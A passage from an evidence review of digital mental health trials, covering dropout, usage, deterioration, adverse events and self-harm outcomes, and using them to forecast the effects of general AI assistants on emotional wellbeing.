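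These averages are poor predictions for any single study. In the app trials, the expected range for a new trial ran from 2% to 68%. Small trials that lost many participants may also have gone unpublished, and Jabir and colleagues found signs of this among the shorter chatbot trials. In an earlier meta-analysis, *Dropout rates in clinical trials of smartphone apps for depressive symptoms* (2020), correcting for publication bias raised the pooled dropout rate from 26.2% to 47.8%, according to MobiHealthNews' *Meta-analysis finds high dropout rates for studies on depression apps*.

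Human support seems to reduce dropout, though not consistently. In the longer chatbot trials, about 20% of people dropped out when the programme included human support and 33% when it did not. The difference was not significant in the shorter trials, only three of which had human support, or when trials of all lengths were combined. Dropout was also lower in chatbot trials that let people enrol in person (15%) than in those that enrolled everyone remotely (28%). Liu and colleagues found lower dropout in app trials with human contact or reminders.

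These comparisons are all between different trials, so better-funded studies could explain some of the gap. But the results fit the evidence on encouragement and guides in iCBT.

Participants who get a programme are more likely to drop out than those who wait for one. In the shorter chatbot trials, the odds of dropping out were 1.52 times as high with a chatbot as on a waiting list, but there was no clear difference when the comparison group was also given an activity. (The paper labels these figures log odds ratios but treats them as ordinary odds ratios.) People on a waiting list have a reason to stay because they get the programme at the end. This uneven dropout is the pattern in the example above, where missing answers in only one group doubled the apparent benefit.

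### How long people use apps outside trials

People use a product for longer in a trial than they otherwise would, because researchers contact them and often pay them to fill in questionnaires. Volunteers also tend to be keen from the start.

*Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel, Muench and colleagues, 2019) used records from a commercial panel of phone users to measure ordinary use of 93 Android apps for anxiety, depression or emotional well-being, each with at least 10,000 installations. For the median app, 3.9% of new users opened it on day 15 and 3.3% on day 30. The day-30 figure was 8.9% for apps that connect people with peers, 6.1% for mood trackers and zero for breathing exercise apps.

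Those figures count only people who opened the app on that day, so someone who used it every Sunday would usually count as absent. Other definitions give higher numbers. The developers of PTSD Coach, an app for post-traumatic stress, found that 41.6% of users were still active after one month and 19.4% after six months, as cited by Baumel and colleagues. *Did Usage of Mental Health Apps Change during COVID-19?* reports that 37% of users in 2019 and 31% in 2020 were using their apps 21 days after starting. But few people finish a fixed course. On the open website of MoodGYM, one of the two courses in the REEACT trial, fewer than 1% of users completed every module.

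Newer records show a similar decline from a higher starting level. *Real-World Meditation App Engagement*, from June 2026, followed 655 users of the meditation app Medito. Of these, 28% used the app on day 7, 19% on day 14 and 16% on day 30. Most had intended to meditate for ten minutes a day, but the median user meditated for a total of 16 minutes over the month.

### The Mexican trial

Low use matters only if people need to keep using a product to benefit from it. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) tested this with Mindsurf, a CBT-based app with a mood diary, self-assessments, guided exercises and an AI agent that holds open conversations and points users to the exercises. The developers restrict the agent to mental health topics, use software to flag signs of acute distress, and have staff review some conversations. Mindsurf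 is therefore closer to a therapy chatbot than to a general assistant, although it allows freer conversation than a fixed course.

The researchers recruited women in Mexico aged 18 to 50 through Facebook and Instagram. Participants had at least mild distress on a short screening questionnaire, low or middle incomes and no graduate education. Of the 1,964 women who signed a pledge to take part, 983 were randomly assigned to get free access to the app, and the other 981 got it six months later.

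| | 1 month | 2 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| App group using the app that week | 56% | 36% | Under 10% |
| Participants answering the survey | 95% | 94% | 82% |
| Gain in mental health, in standard deviations | 0.31 (0.23 to 0.38) | 0.32 (0.24 to 0.40) | 0.25 (0.16 to 0.33) |
| Increase in psychotherapy attendance, in percentage points | 3 | 5 | 8 |

In the first week, 82% of the app group used the app. By the sixth month fewer than one in ten did, but four in five women still answered the survey, with almost the same response rate in both groups. Dropout was therefore fairly low despite the decline in use, which makes the result more trustworthy than it would seem from the usage figures alone.

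Over the six months, the app group scored 0.29 standard deviations better than the control group on an index of depression, anxiety, stress and well-being. The trial's public registration, *Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fabregas and Vazquez, 2025), lists the same four measures as the primary outcomes. Depression scores were 1.6 points lower on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about death and self-harm, and anxiety scores were 1.0 point lower on the GAD-7. Half of the app group had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of the control group. Severe depression was also less common, by 2.7 percentage points from a base of 10%. These figures compare whole groups, so the app could have made a minority of women worse without the figures showing it.

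The women with the app also slept about ten minutes longer a night, felt less lonely and missed 16% fewer days of work. They were 3 percentage points more likely to be in paid work, from a base of 50%. The app had no overall effect on tests of attention and effort.

The researchers had asked experts to forecast the results. The experts came close on use at eight weeks (they predicted 33%, and the actual figure was 36%) but expected a gain of 0.12 standard deviations, less than half of what the trial found.

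Access to the app led more women to see a therapist. In the control group, 15% had attended psychotherapy in the previous month, and the app raised this by about 5 percentage points, a relative increase of 35%. The rise came mainly from women with moderate or severe distress at the start. Only four women contacted a therapist through the app. Angelucci and colleagues suggest that the app made symptoms more manageable, which made therapy easier to arrange or more useful. They estimate that the extra therapy explains at most 5% of the improvement in mental health.

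The control group was effectively on a waiting list, although the women could seek other care, so the gain of 0.29 may be larger than it would be against a more demanding comparison. It is within the range of 0.15 to 0.35 that the trials of unguided programmes suggest.

### Why the gains might outlast the use

Angelucci and colleagues argue that women learned useful practices early and kept them up after they stopped opening the app. At six months, the app group reported doing breathing exercises, following sleep routines and being kinder to themselves, each on about 0.4 more days a week than the control group. Improvements in sleep and daily habits accounted for 34% to 48% of the gain in mental health, depending on the month.

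This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers randomly assigned the app but not the practices, so better habits could be a result of recovery as well as a cause. A woman who feels less depressed will often sleep better and go out more. An extra 0.4 days a week is also modest, roughly one more day of breathing exercises every two and a half weeks. The app group's increase in writing about their feelings faded quickly, from 0.84 extra days a week at two months to 0.26 at six.

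An early lift in mood could also have lasted for other reasons, such as a return to work or a repaired friendship. The researchers checked whether the women were just reporting what they thought the study team wanted to hear. In the final survey, the team told a random fifth of participants that it expected the app to improve well-being. Hearing this did not lead women in the app group to report better mental health.

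Several findings would count against the idea that continued practice makes the gains last. In a later follow-up, women who had given up the practices might be doing as well as those who had kept them up. In a trial, an app with conversation but no exercises might produce gains that lasted just as long. Researchers could also send random reminders to practise after people stop using the app. If the reminders led to more practice but no better mental health, the practices would be an unlikely explanation.

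People also stop using apps for less encouraging reasons. *Operationalizing Engagement With an Interpretation Bias Smartphone App Intervention* lists several explanations from earlier research. Users may have got what they needed, but the app may also have lost its novelty, tired them out or had technical faults, or they may have had no one to hold them accountable. A lasting average gain is compatible with some women leaving because they felt better and others because the app didn't help them.

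### Whether more use brings more benefit

The link between completing sessions and improving in the iCBT trials could run in either direction, but the Mexican trial included a better test of whether more use helps. After three months, the researchers randomly gave half of the app group another three months of full access, while the other half kept only the mood diary. Those with longer access used the app for 242 minutes in total, compared with 174 minutes for the others. Their mental health was no better at six months. The difference was −0.03 standard deviations (confidence interval about −0.16 to 0.10), so a small added benefit remains possible.

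The extra 68 minutes come to about five minutes a week over the final three months. Most of the use took place in the first month, when the researchers did not vary how much the women used the app. The trial therefore shows that a little more late use adds little or nothing, but not how much early use people need or what several hours a week would do.

Comparisons between individual users point the same way, although they are weaker evidence. The researchers estimated that women who used Mindsurf for 151 minutes in the first month gained only 0.01 standard deviations more than women who used it for 20 minutes. *A Personalized, Transdiagnostic Smartphone Intervention (Mello) Targeting Repetitive Negative Thinking*, a pilot trial with young people, also found no significant link between use and improvement, but it had only 29 app users and could have missed a moderate link.

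These results cast doubt on judging a product by its usage. *Engagement With Meditation Apps*, from February 2026, found that only about 5% of surveyed users practised at the level that earlier research links to meaningful change. If benefit does not depend closely on the amount of use, more than 5% of users may be benefiting.

### What changes with a general assistant

Someone who brings a problem to a general assistant has already opened it, perhaps to write an email, and will probably open it again the next day for another reason. Ordinary retention figures are therefore a poor measure of whether people keep using it for emotional support. A person who discusses a divorce once in March and then uses the assistant for spreadsheets until December counts as a retained user all year. Completion rates don't apply either, because there is no course to complete.

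The risk may therefore shift from too little use to unlimited use without a plan. Women in the Mexican trial had access to Mindsurf for six months and used it for an average of about nine minutes a week. A teacher who spends an hour one evening describing a staff meeting to a general assistant has already reached about a quarter of their average six-month total. Few people in the programme trials used a product that heavily, so the low rates of harm in those trials are weak evidence that heavy use is safe. The trials that measured loneliness and emotional dependence provide more direct evidence about heavy use.

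Mindsurf's users did resemble users of a general assistant in their timing. They started 37% of their sessions between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m., and most followed no regular pattern from day to day. People can evidently benefit from support they use only when they want it, at least when it includes exercises.

Greater use of general assistants justifies only a small increase in the forecast benefit. The average effects in these trials include people who never opened the product, so it is reasonable to forecast a slightly larger effect for people who have all started talking to an assistant. In the Mexican trial, the estimated gain was 0.33 standard deviations among women who downloaded the app, compared with 0.29 among all women offered it. Nothing in the trial supports a further increase for people who keep talking for months.

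How long the benefit lasts may depend on what the assistant gives people to do. If people improve because of the practices they take up, an assistant that helps someone set up a sleep routine could provide a lasting benefit in one conversation, while an assistant that only listens might not.

The rise in psychotherapy is also an uncertain basis for predicting the effects of general assistants. It shows that AI support doesn't necessarily draw people away from therapists, but Mindsurf presents itself as mental health care and offers referrals. Someone who uses a general assistant may never come to see their problem as one for a therapist, or may feel that the assistant is enough treatment.

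Better evidence would come from following people from the first time they raise a problem with an assistant and recording how often they return to it, how long they spend, whether they make a plan and carry it out, and how their symptoms change. Companies' totals of weekly users don't include this information. Kuta and colleagues recorded how many sessions people completed with ChatGPT in a trial, but completing set sessions is different from coming back unprompted. To find out whether heavy use helps or harms, researchers would also have to randomly assign people to different amounts of use, such as unlimited conversation or a few short sessions that each end in a plan.

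## Deterioration and adverse events in trials

A minority of women in the Mexican trial could have got worse even though the average improved. Researchers who have counted such people in other trials usually find fewer in the programme groups than in the comparison groups. But these counts include only worsening symptom scores, mostly over a few months. Many trials do not report other harms, and even the pooled analyses are too small to detect rare ones.

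### When a worse score counts as deterioration

A person whose depression has not changed may score 12 on the PHQ-9 one week and 14 the next, perhaps after a bad night. To avoid counting this as harm, researchers commonly use the reliable change index (RCI), which compares a person's change in score with the change that measurement error alone would produce:

RCI = (score after − score before) / (SD × √(2 × (1 − *r*)))

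SD is the standard deviation of participants' starting scores. The reliability, *r*, measures how closely people's scores agree when they take the same questionnaire twice, and a value of 1 would mean no measurement error. The formula includes a factor of 2 because both scores contain measurement error. An RCI above 1.96 counts as reliable deterioration. Measurement error alone would put only about 2.5% of unchanged people above this threshold.

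Karyotaki, Kemmeren and colleagues (2018), in *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?*, used a reliability of 0.84 for the PHQ-9. With a standard deviation of 5, the threshold is:

1.96 × 5 × √(2 × (1 − 0.84)) = 1.96 × 5 × √0.32 ≈ 5.5 points

PHQ-9 scores are whole numbers, so a person's score has to rise by at least 6 points to count as deterioration. Someone who goes from 12 to 17 does not count, even though they have moved from moderate to moderately severe depression. The scale also stops at 27, so a person who starts at 22 or higher can never count, however much worse they become.

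### How many people get worse

Karyotaki and colleagues applied this rule to the 13 trials of unguided iCBT that they had used to estimate its benefit. Among 3,805 people, 5.8% of those offered a course had reliably deteriorated by the end of treatment, 6 to 16 weeks after they entered the trial, compared with 9.1% of those in the comparison groups. The odds ratio was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.83), and about one fewer person deteriorated for every 30 offered a course. When the researchers counted any rise of a point or more as deterioration, the rates were 26.2% and 35.3%.

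Missing scores are the main weakness. About 28% of people in the course groups gave no final score, compared with 22% in the comparison groups, and some may have left because they felt worse. The researchers estimated the missing scores by assuming that people who left fared like similar people who stayed. Among those who did answer, 6.1% of the course groups and 9.1% of the comparison groups had deteriorated. By a rough calculation, if the missing people in the comparison groups deteriorated at the same rate as those who answered, about 17% of the missing course users would have to have deteriorated to erase the difference. That is possible, but it is nearly three times the rate among course users who answered.

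Four other pooled analyses cover different programmes and people. *Does Internet-based guided-self-help for depression cause harm?* (Ebert, Donkin and colleagues, 2016) combined individual records from 18 trials of guided programmes. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (Linardon, Fuller-Tyszkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) pooled published results from trials of apps. *Modifiers of effectiveness and deterioration, and prognostic factors of adherence* (Ciharova, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2026) studied online programmes for depression during pregnancy and the year after birth. MDedge's *Who's best suited for Internet-based CBT?* (2017) reports an analysis of 29 iCBT trials that Alexander Rozental presented at a 2017 conference.

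| Programme | Data | Deteriorated with programme | Deteriorated in comparison group | Relative odds or risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided iCBT (Karyotaki and colleagues) | 3,805 people | 5.8% | 9.1% | 0.62 (0.46 to 0.83) |
| Guided programmes (Ebert and colleagues) | 2,079 people | 3.4% | 7.6% | 0.47 (0.29 to 0.75) |
| Apps (Linardon and colleagues) | 13 app groups | 6.7% | Not pooled separately | 0.79 (0.62 to 1.01) |
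| Perinatal programmes (Ciharova and colleagues) | 1,094 people | Not pooled separately | Not pooled separately | 0.80 (0.49 to 1.32) |
| iCBT (Rozental, in MDedge) | 2,866 people | 5.8% | 17.4% (waiting lists) | Not reported |

All five estimates favour the programmes, although the intervals for apps and perinatal programmes include no difference. The interval for apps ranges from a useful reduction in deterioration to a negligible increase.

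The choice of comparison group affects estimates of deterioration as well as benefit. Rozental's deterioration rate of 17.4% on waiting lists is nearly twice the 9.1% that Karyotaki and colleagues found in a mixture of waiting lists, usual care and other controls. If waiting for treatment slows people's recovery, it probably also makes more of them deteriorate, so a programme compared with a waiting list will look more protective than it is.

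The table also gives weak evidence that human guides help by noticing when someone is getting worse. Guided programmes had the lowest deterioration rate, and they reduced deterioration more, relative to their comparison groups, than unguided iCBT did in the analysis by Karyotaki and colleagues. But the guided and unguided figures come from different sets of trials, and their confidence intervals overlap widely. (Ebert and colleagues report a relative risk and Karyotaki and colleagues report an odds ratio, but the two are nearly equal for uncommon outcomes.) Guided programmes also have larger average benefits, which would reduce deterioration even if no guide ever spotted a problem.

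### Who gets worse, and when

Karyotaki and colleagues looked for groups in which unguided courses did more harm or less good. The characteristics that did not significantly affect benefit, including age, education and initial severity, did not significantly affect deterioration either. Participants who completed more of their course were no less likely to deteriorate than those who completed less. Ciharova and colleagues also found no such differences in their perinatal trials.

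Ebert and colleagues found one exception. Among people with no more than a high school education, 10.2% deteriorated in guided programmes and 6.3% in the comparison groups, while better-educated people did clearly better with a programme. The researchers suggest that the written material may have been too difficult for some participants and left them feeling hopeless. That is plausible, but the increase among less-educated people was not significant on its own (relative risk 1.72, 0.53 to 5.61). The researchers also tested twelve characteristics, and twelve independent tests would have about a 46% chance of producing at least one false positive. The larger analysis of unguided courses did not find the same pattern.

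If reading difficulty were the cause, a general assistant might do better, because users can ask it to explain things more simply. But less-educated users might find it harder to spot a bad answer. These trials provide no evidence for either possibility.

Few trials followed people for long. In the four comparisons of guided programmes that lasted at least six months, 6.0% of programme users and 5.3% of the comparison groups had deteriorated by then, with a wide interval around the difference. In the app trial by Kerber and colleagues, the difference between groups also shrank over time. After eight weeks, depression had worsened in 7.9% of the app group and 13% of the usual-care group, based on the smallest change that earlier studies judged clinically important. At a later follow-up the rates were 9% and 10%, but only 40% of the app group and 59% of the control group provided data. The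 programmes may delay some deterioration instead of preventing it, or the later data may be too sparse to show a lasting difference.

### How trials record other harms

Worsening symptoms are the easiest harm to count because trials already collect symptom scores, but researchers have to ask about other harms. Linardon and colleagues found that only 55 of 171 app trials reported on adverse events. Trials in people with schizophrenia and trials of symptom-tracking apps were more likely to do so.

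Reviews of other digital programmes had similar findings. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Taher, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) covered 23 studies selected because they addressed safety, yet eight had collected no safety data and two had recorded only what participants reported unprompted. *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Gómez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues, 2023) examined 23 completed trials from a public registry. Sixteen mentioned adverse events in their documents, and six reported that any had occurred.

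A statement that no adverse events occurred can also be misleading. Taher and colleagues found seven studies that made such a statement, but in one of them some participants' symptoms had worsened. In another, a trial of 3,755 students, an online insomnia course led to a sustained increase in symptoms of mania. The researchers had measured these changes but had not classed them as adverse events.

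Some harms are recorded only as reasons for leaving a trial. Gómez Bergin and colleagues found several reasons for dropout that met other trials' definitions of an adverse event, including serious adverse events. *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment* (2025) reviewed 77 studies in which people tracked their mood and found that only 15 reported adverse events, which they did through dropout figures. As the review points out, these figures are a poor substitute for asking every participant, because they miss anyone who had a bad experience and stayed.

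Trials also define adverse events differently. Three of the trials in the registry review used symptom checklists, while five listed fatal or life-threatening events plus other items that differed between trials. In *Unguided bibliotherapy and digital self-help interventions based on cognitive behavioural therapy*, a 2026 trial with university students, the most common adverse events were fever and colds, which the self-help course did not cause. A trial that records everything will report more adverse events than one that records little, so a raw count is a poor guide to safety. The difference between randomly assigned groups that answered the same questions is more informative.

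A consensus statement by Rozental and colleagues proposed separating negative effects into seven kinds, and *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents* (Dülsen and Baumeister, 2024) applied this scheme. In the scheme, "adverse event" is narrower than its usual meaning of any harmful occurrence during a trial, and "dropout" means leaving treatment. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

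| Negative effect | Meaning | Possible example with a general assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | Target symptoms worsen on a validated questionnaire | PHQ-9 score rises from 11 to 18 |
| Adverse event | The person feels that the treatment probably made the target symptoms worse | Mood sinks after each long conversation about a divorce |
| Severe adverse event | An event during treatment that requires intensive care | Admission to a psychiatric ward |
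| Novel symptom | A new psychological symptom, unrelated to the original problem | Someone with low mood becomes suspicious of neighbours |
| Dropout | The person ends treatment early | A user gives up on all help after a hurtful reply |
| Non-response | The expected improvement does not happen | Months of conversation with no change in symptoms |
| Unwanted event | Any other negative effect during treatment | A friendship ends after the user follows poor advice |

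Most trials measure worsening symptoms well, but not damage to relationships. The PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, has no question about friendships, and a user who feels calmer after cutting off a friend could even score as less depressed.

*Methodological quality in randomised clinical trials of mental health apps* (Linardon, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tracked 20 indicators of quality in app trials published since 2011 and found "minimal evidence of improvements" overall. Social Care Today's *Better studies of mental health apps needed* (2025) does note some progress in the reporting of adverse events.

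### Unwanted effects that users describe

When researchers do ask users about unpleasant experiences, a sizeable minority report them. Taher and colleagues summarise a study of 81 people with depression who took an online course in positive psychology. At the end, 22.6% felt that they or their problems had not been taken seriously, and 8.1% felt dependent on the course. Nobody reported either feeling at follow-up. The study had no comparison group, but these complaints are about the course itself, so natural recovery or bad luck cannot easily explain them.

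People may be less likely to feel that they aren't being taken seriously with a general assistant than with a digital course, because the assistant responds to what each person writes. They may be more likely to become dependent on the assistant, because it has no set end date.

Other users found that a product kept their attention on their illness. In a trial of EMPOWER, an app that asks people with schizophrenia about early signs of relapse, 11 of the 42 people given the app had a total of 13 problems related to it. These included four cases of unhelpful rumination, and some participants said the questions forced them to think about being unwell. Two became more paranoid. One person was briefly hospitalized for a physical complaint, which they linked partly to feeling overwhelmed after installing the app.

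EMPOWER's researchers learned much of this because peer support workers phoned participants every two weeks. An unguided product without these calls could cause the same problems without anyone hearing of them. In the registry review, trials with human support were more likely to mention adverse events (9 of 11, versus 6 of 12 with none or only remote support), although they did not report more events.

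Treatment can work even when it has unpleasant effects. In a trial of online CBT for people preoccupied with imagined or slight flaws in their appearance, 32% of the CBT group reported mild adverse events, compared with 13% of a group given online supportive therapy. Some of these events came from exercises in which people face what they fear, and most had passed within three months. People who reported them were about as likely to respond to treatment as people who did not. Users of a general assistant may also feel worse for a while after an honest conversation, so feeling worse for one evening is weak evidence of harm.

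### How a programme can harm some people and still reduce deterioration

The figures for unguided iCBT imply that among 1,000 people, 91 would deteriorate without a course and 58 with one. The simplest explanation is that the course prevents deterioration in 33 people and causes it in none. But the totals would be the same if it prevented deterioration in 53 and caused it in 20 others. In the most extreme case, it would protect all 91 and harm a different 58. Trial data cannot show which case is true, because nobody goes through the same three months both with and without the course.

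Looking for groups that do worse helps narrow down who might be harmed. If courses harmed older people, for example, the analysis by Karyotaki and colleagues would probably have shown some sign of it. But the researchers could not examine how long people had been depressed or how many earlier episodes they had had, either of which might matter.

The reduction in deterioration, from 9.1% to 5.8%, is consistent with a small benefit spread fairly evenly across participants. The average benefit in the same trials was 0.27 standard deviations. If the course improved everyone's score by that amount, and changes in scores follow a bell curve and vary about as much as the scores themselves, the deterioration rate would fall from 9.1% to about 5.4%. The data therefore give no sign that the courses harmed a large group, though harm to one participant in a hundred could still go unnoticed.

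### Harms too rare for trials to detect

Serious harms such as a first psychotic episode or a suicide are much rarer than a 6-point rise on the PHQ-9. If the true rate of some harm is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* people is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Seeing no cases would be surprising, meaning a chance below 5%, if *p* were higher than about 3/*n*. This is known as the rule of three.

With no cases among 147 people, the true rate could still be as high as 3/147, or about 2%. In a product with a million distressed users, that would mean up to 20,000 cases. Even if there were no cases among all 2,220 people offered a course in the trials of unguided iCBT, the rate could still be as high as about 1 in 740.

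Most serious harms also happen to people who use no product, so a single case proves little and researchers have to compare rates. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the rate without the product and *p*₂ the rate with it. The value 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose a harm normally affects 1 in 10,000 people over the study period and the product doubles it:

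*n* = 7.84 × 0.0003 / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000 people per group

Detecting a doubling in the rate of an adverse event from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 would take about 23,500 people per group, with about 24 cases expected in one group and 47 in the other. Detecting a doubling from 1 in 100 would take about 2,350 people per group, or 4,700 in total. The unguided iCBT analysis included 3,805 people, which is too few to detect either change.

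Trials of programmes can neither establish nor rule out a doubling of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people, yet among 12 million users such a doubling would mean 1,200 more people harmed. Pooling more trials would help only if they all recorded that harm, and most do not.

### A starting forecast for general assistants

The trials support a rough forecast of common deterioration. An assistant's expected benefit is 0.15 to 0.35 standard deviations compared with usual care. If an assistant helped everyone by the same amount, the bell-curve calculation would give a reliable deterioration rate of about 5% to 7% over two to four months, compared with 9% for similar people without an assistant.

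Users are less likely to benefit equally from open conversation than from a fixed course. An assistant may help one user plan the week and agree with another that nobody can be trusted. Outcomes would then vary more, and more people would deteriorate even if the average user benefited. Suppose the average benefit is 0.15 but changes in people's scores vary 20% more than they would without the assistant. About 11% would then deteriorate, which is more than with no assistant. The 20% is only an illustration, but a modest increase in variation could cancel the protection against deterioration that the programme trials found.

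A reasonable starting range for the deterioration rate is therefore 5% to 11%, which includes the rate without an assistant. Trials that report deterioration after people talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o can test this range directly.

The range applies to people like those in the trials. Of the 23 trials in the registry review, 13 excluded people with more serious or lasting illness, 10 excluded suicidal people and 7 excluded people who misused drugs or alcohol. All of these people can use general assistants. Trials that deliberately enrolled people at risk of suicide or self-harm are a better guide to what happens when such people are not excluded.

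## Trials with people at risk of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders

Researchers usually exclude people at risk of suicide from trials of digital programmes, so there is little evidence about some of the people most likely to use general assistants heavily. In the trials that did enrol them, programmes written for suicidal thinking reduced it slightly for a while, but in the largest trial, patients offered a short online skills course harmed themselves more often than patients offered nothing extra.

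### Whom researchers exclude

In *Suicide risk management in research on internet-based interventions for depression*, Sander, Gerhardinger and colleagues (2020) found that 17 of 24 trials (71%) excluded people at risk of suicide. In *The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior*, Jaroszewski, Bailen and colleagues (2025) cite reviews reporting that 60% to 90% of digital trials for depression and anxiety excluded them.

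The exclusion criteria varied widely. In REEACT, a GP judged whether the patient was actively suicidal, while another team excluded anyone who had ever attempted suicide. Five teams relied on a single questionnaire item. In a South African study of the Vimbo app, researchers used the last question of the PHQ-9 and excluded anyone who had thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half of the past 14 days. *Self-Guided Smartphone App (Vimbo) for the Reduction of Symptoms of Depression* reports that this ruled out 36 people, compared with 4 for technical requirements.

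The protocol in *Effectiveness of the Wellness Together Canada Portal* excludes people at risk of suicide and withdraws anyone who reports suicidal thoughts at a later assessment. The researchers could count how often such thoughts began, but they would not learn what happened to those people afterwards.

Many teams also exclude people with psychosis, who lose touch with reality, or bipolar disorder, which involves periods of mania (abnormally high mood and energy). People in psychotherapy are often ineligible too. The MindDoc trial excluded all three groups, as did the trial that Jaroszewski and colleagues analysed, which tested an app for people preoccupied with flaws in their appearance. The Swedish trial in *Suicidal ideation following internet-delivered tailored CBT for depression* excluded people who had suicidal plans, were in other psychotherapy or had a severe condition such as anorexia.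 Researchers tend to be more lenient about medication, and the Swedish team accepted people on a stable dose.

Even trials of suicide-prevention programmes leave out some of the people at highest risk. Two Australian trials, reported in *The effect of a therapeutic smartphone application on suicidal ideation* and *Effectiveness of a Web-Based Self-Help Program for Suicidal Thinking*, recruited people with suicidal thoughts but excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past month or had a psychotic disorder.

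Researchers use these rules because they may be unable to respond quickly to someone in danger, and because ethics boards may refuse to approve a trial without such exclusions. But four of the researchers Sander and colleagues consulted thought it unethical to exclude people who might benefit. Godinho, Schell and Cunningham (2024) note in *Remaining Between the Cracks* that the rules can also have other effects on who takes part.

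Participants can have suicidal thoughts during a trial even if it excludes people who have had them recently. Jaroszewski and colleagues followed 80 people who had no active suicidal thoughts in the month before they joined. During treatment, 34 of them (42.5%) reported at least once that life felt empty or that they had thought about death or suicide. None attempted suicide, but with only 80 people, the true rate of attempts could be nearly 4%. The participants had coaches, and clinicians followed up worrying answers by phone.

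General assistants apply none of these criteria, so their users include the people these trials left out. These people start with a higher risk of serious harm and may also respond differently to the same help. A programme can help with one problem and worsen another. The online insomnia course, for example, increased symptoms of mania among students.

### Programmes aimed at suicidal thinking

In *Suicide prevention using self-guided digital interventions*, Torok, Han and colleagues (2020) pooled 16 randomised comparisons with 4,398 participants. The programmes targeted suicidal thinking directly in ten comparisons and depression in the other six, where researchers also recorded suicidal thoughts. None included support from a clinician or coach.

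The direct programmes reduced suicidal thinking by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.35) at the end of treatment. The depression programmes reduced it by 0.12, which was not statistically significant (−0.01 to 0.25). The difference between the two effects is 0.11 (−0.07 to 0.29) by a rough calculation from the published standard errors, so the data do not establish that the direct programmes work better. Torok and colleagues' conclusion that programmes should address suicidal thinking directly is still reasonable, and they cite similar findings for face-to-face therapy.

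Five trials had usable follow-up data, collected about 16 weeks after treatment on average, and by then the programmes had no detectable effect (0.01, −0.13 to 0.15). There is even less evidence on behaviour. Five comparisons gave an odds ratio of 0.74 for suicidal plans or attempts (0.53 to 1.04), but only two of them measured attempts. A programme that makes suicidal thoughts less frequent may not prevent attempts, and these trials were too small to show whether it does.

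Newer pooled analyses disagree about the size of the benefit. *Effects of Digital Psychotherapy on Suicide* (Oh, Ho and colleagues, 2024) found an effect of 0.49 across nine trials, most of which measured suicidal thoughts. *Digital Interventions for Suicide Prevention* (2025) found an effect of only 0.11 (0.00 to 0.23) across 16 trials with 5,426 people. Its programmes did better than waiting lists but not significantly better than usual care or another activity. They had no significant effect among adolescents.

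The lower estimate is the safer guide for general assistants because it comes from more trials and usual care is the relevant comparison. It also fits the review by Kulke and colleagues, in which standalone apps had no significant effect on suicidal thoughts. We should not assume that an assistant that helps someone feel less depressed also reduces suicidal thinking unless a trial has measured it.

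### The trial with nearly 19,000 patients

Most trials in this field are too small to count acts of self-harm. *Clinical Trial Evidence on Suicide Risk Assessment and Prevention Strategies* reviewed eight completed studies, five of which had fewer than 300 participants. The largest had 18,882, the number that Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2022) enrolled in *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training*.

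The researchers worked with four US health systems whose clinics routinely gave patients the PHQ-9. They looked for adults who reported thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half of the past 14 days, which is the same answer that disqualified people from the Vimbo study. They then randomly assigned these patients to one of three groups:

- Patients in the usual-care group continued with whatever treatment they already had.
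- Patients in the care management group were also offered regular checks of their suicide risk, with messages encouraging them to attend follow-up appointments.
- Patients in the skills group were instead offered an online course with videos on four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), a treatment developed for people who repeatedly harm themselves. The skills were mindfulness, mindfulness of current emotion, paced breathing and "opposite action", which means acting against the urge that an unhelpful emotion brings. A coach sent messages to encourage practice.

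Both offers lasted up to 12 months and reached patients mainly through the health system's online messaging. The researchers counted self-harm for 18 months using medical and death records, so they did not need patients to fill in questionnaires. The analysis was intention-to-treat, so it included patients who ignored the offer.

| | Usual care | Care management | Skills course |
|---|---|---|---|
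| Patients analysed | 6,187 | 6,230 | 6,227 |
| Took part in the programme | Not applicable | 31% | 39% |
| Patients with recorded self-harm | 162 | 172 | 206 |
| Estimated rate over 18 months | 3.10% | 3.27% | 3.92% |
| Hazard ratio for any self-harm | Reference | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |
| Hazard ratio for severe self-harm | Reference | 1.03 (0.71 to 1.51) | 1.34 (0.94 to 1.91) |

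A hazard ratio compares how often an event occurs in two groups over time, among people who have not yet had it. The figure of 1.29 means that patients offered the skills course had a 29% higher rate of self-harm than patients in usual care. In absolute terms, about eight more people per 1,000 harmed themselves over 18 months. The intervals are 97.5% rather than the usual 95%, a stricter standard that suits a trial with two comparisons. (The usual-care rate of 3.10% comes from Psychiatric News' *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022). The trial's abstract gives 3.27% for that group too, apparently by mistake.)

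Across the three groups, 45 of the 540 events were deaths. The skills course was associated with a similar increase in severe self-harm, meaning death or a hospital stay, but the confidence interval is compatible with no difference. When the researchers used a broader definition that added some injuries and poisonings not originally recorded as self-harm, the hazard ratio fell to 1.17 (0.97 to 1.41).

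### Why the skills course might have done harm

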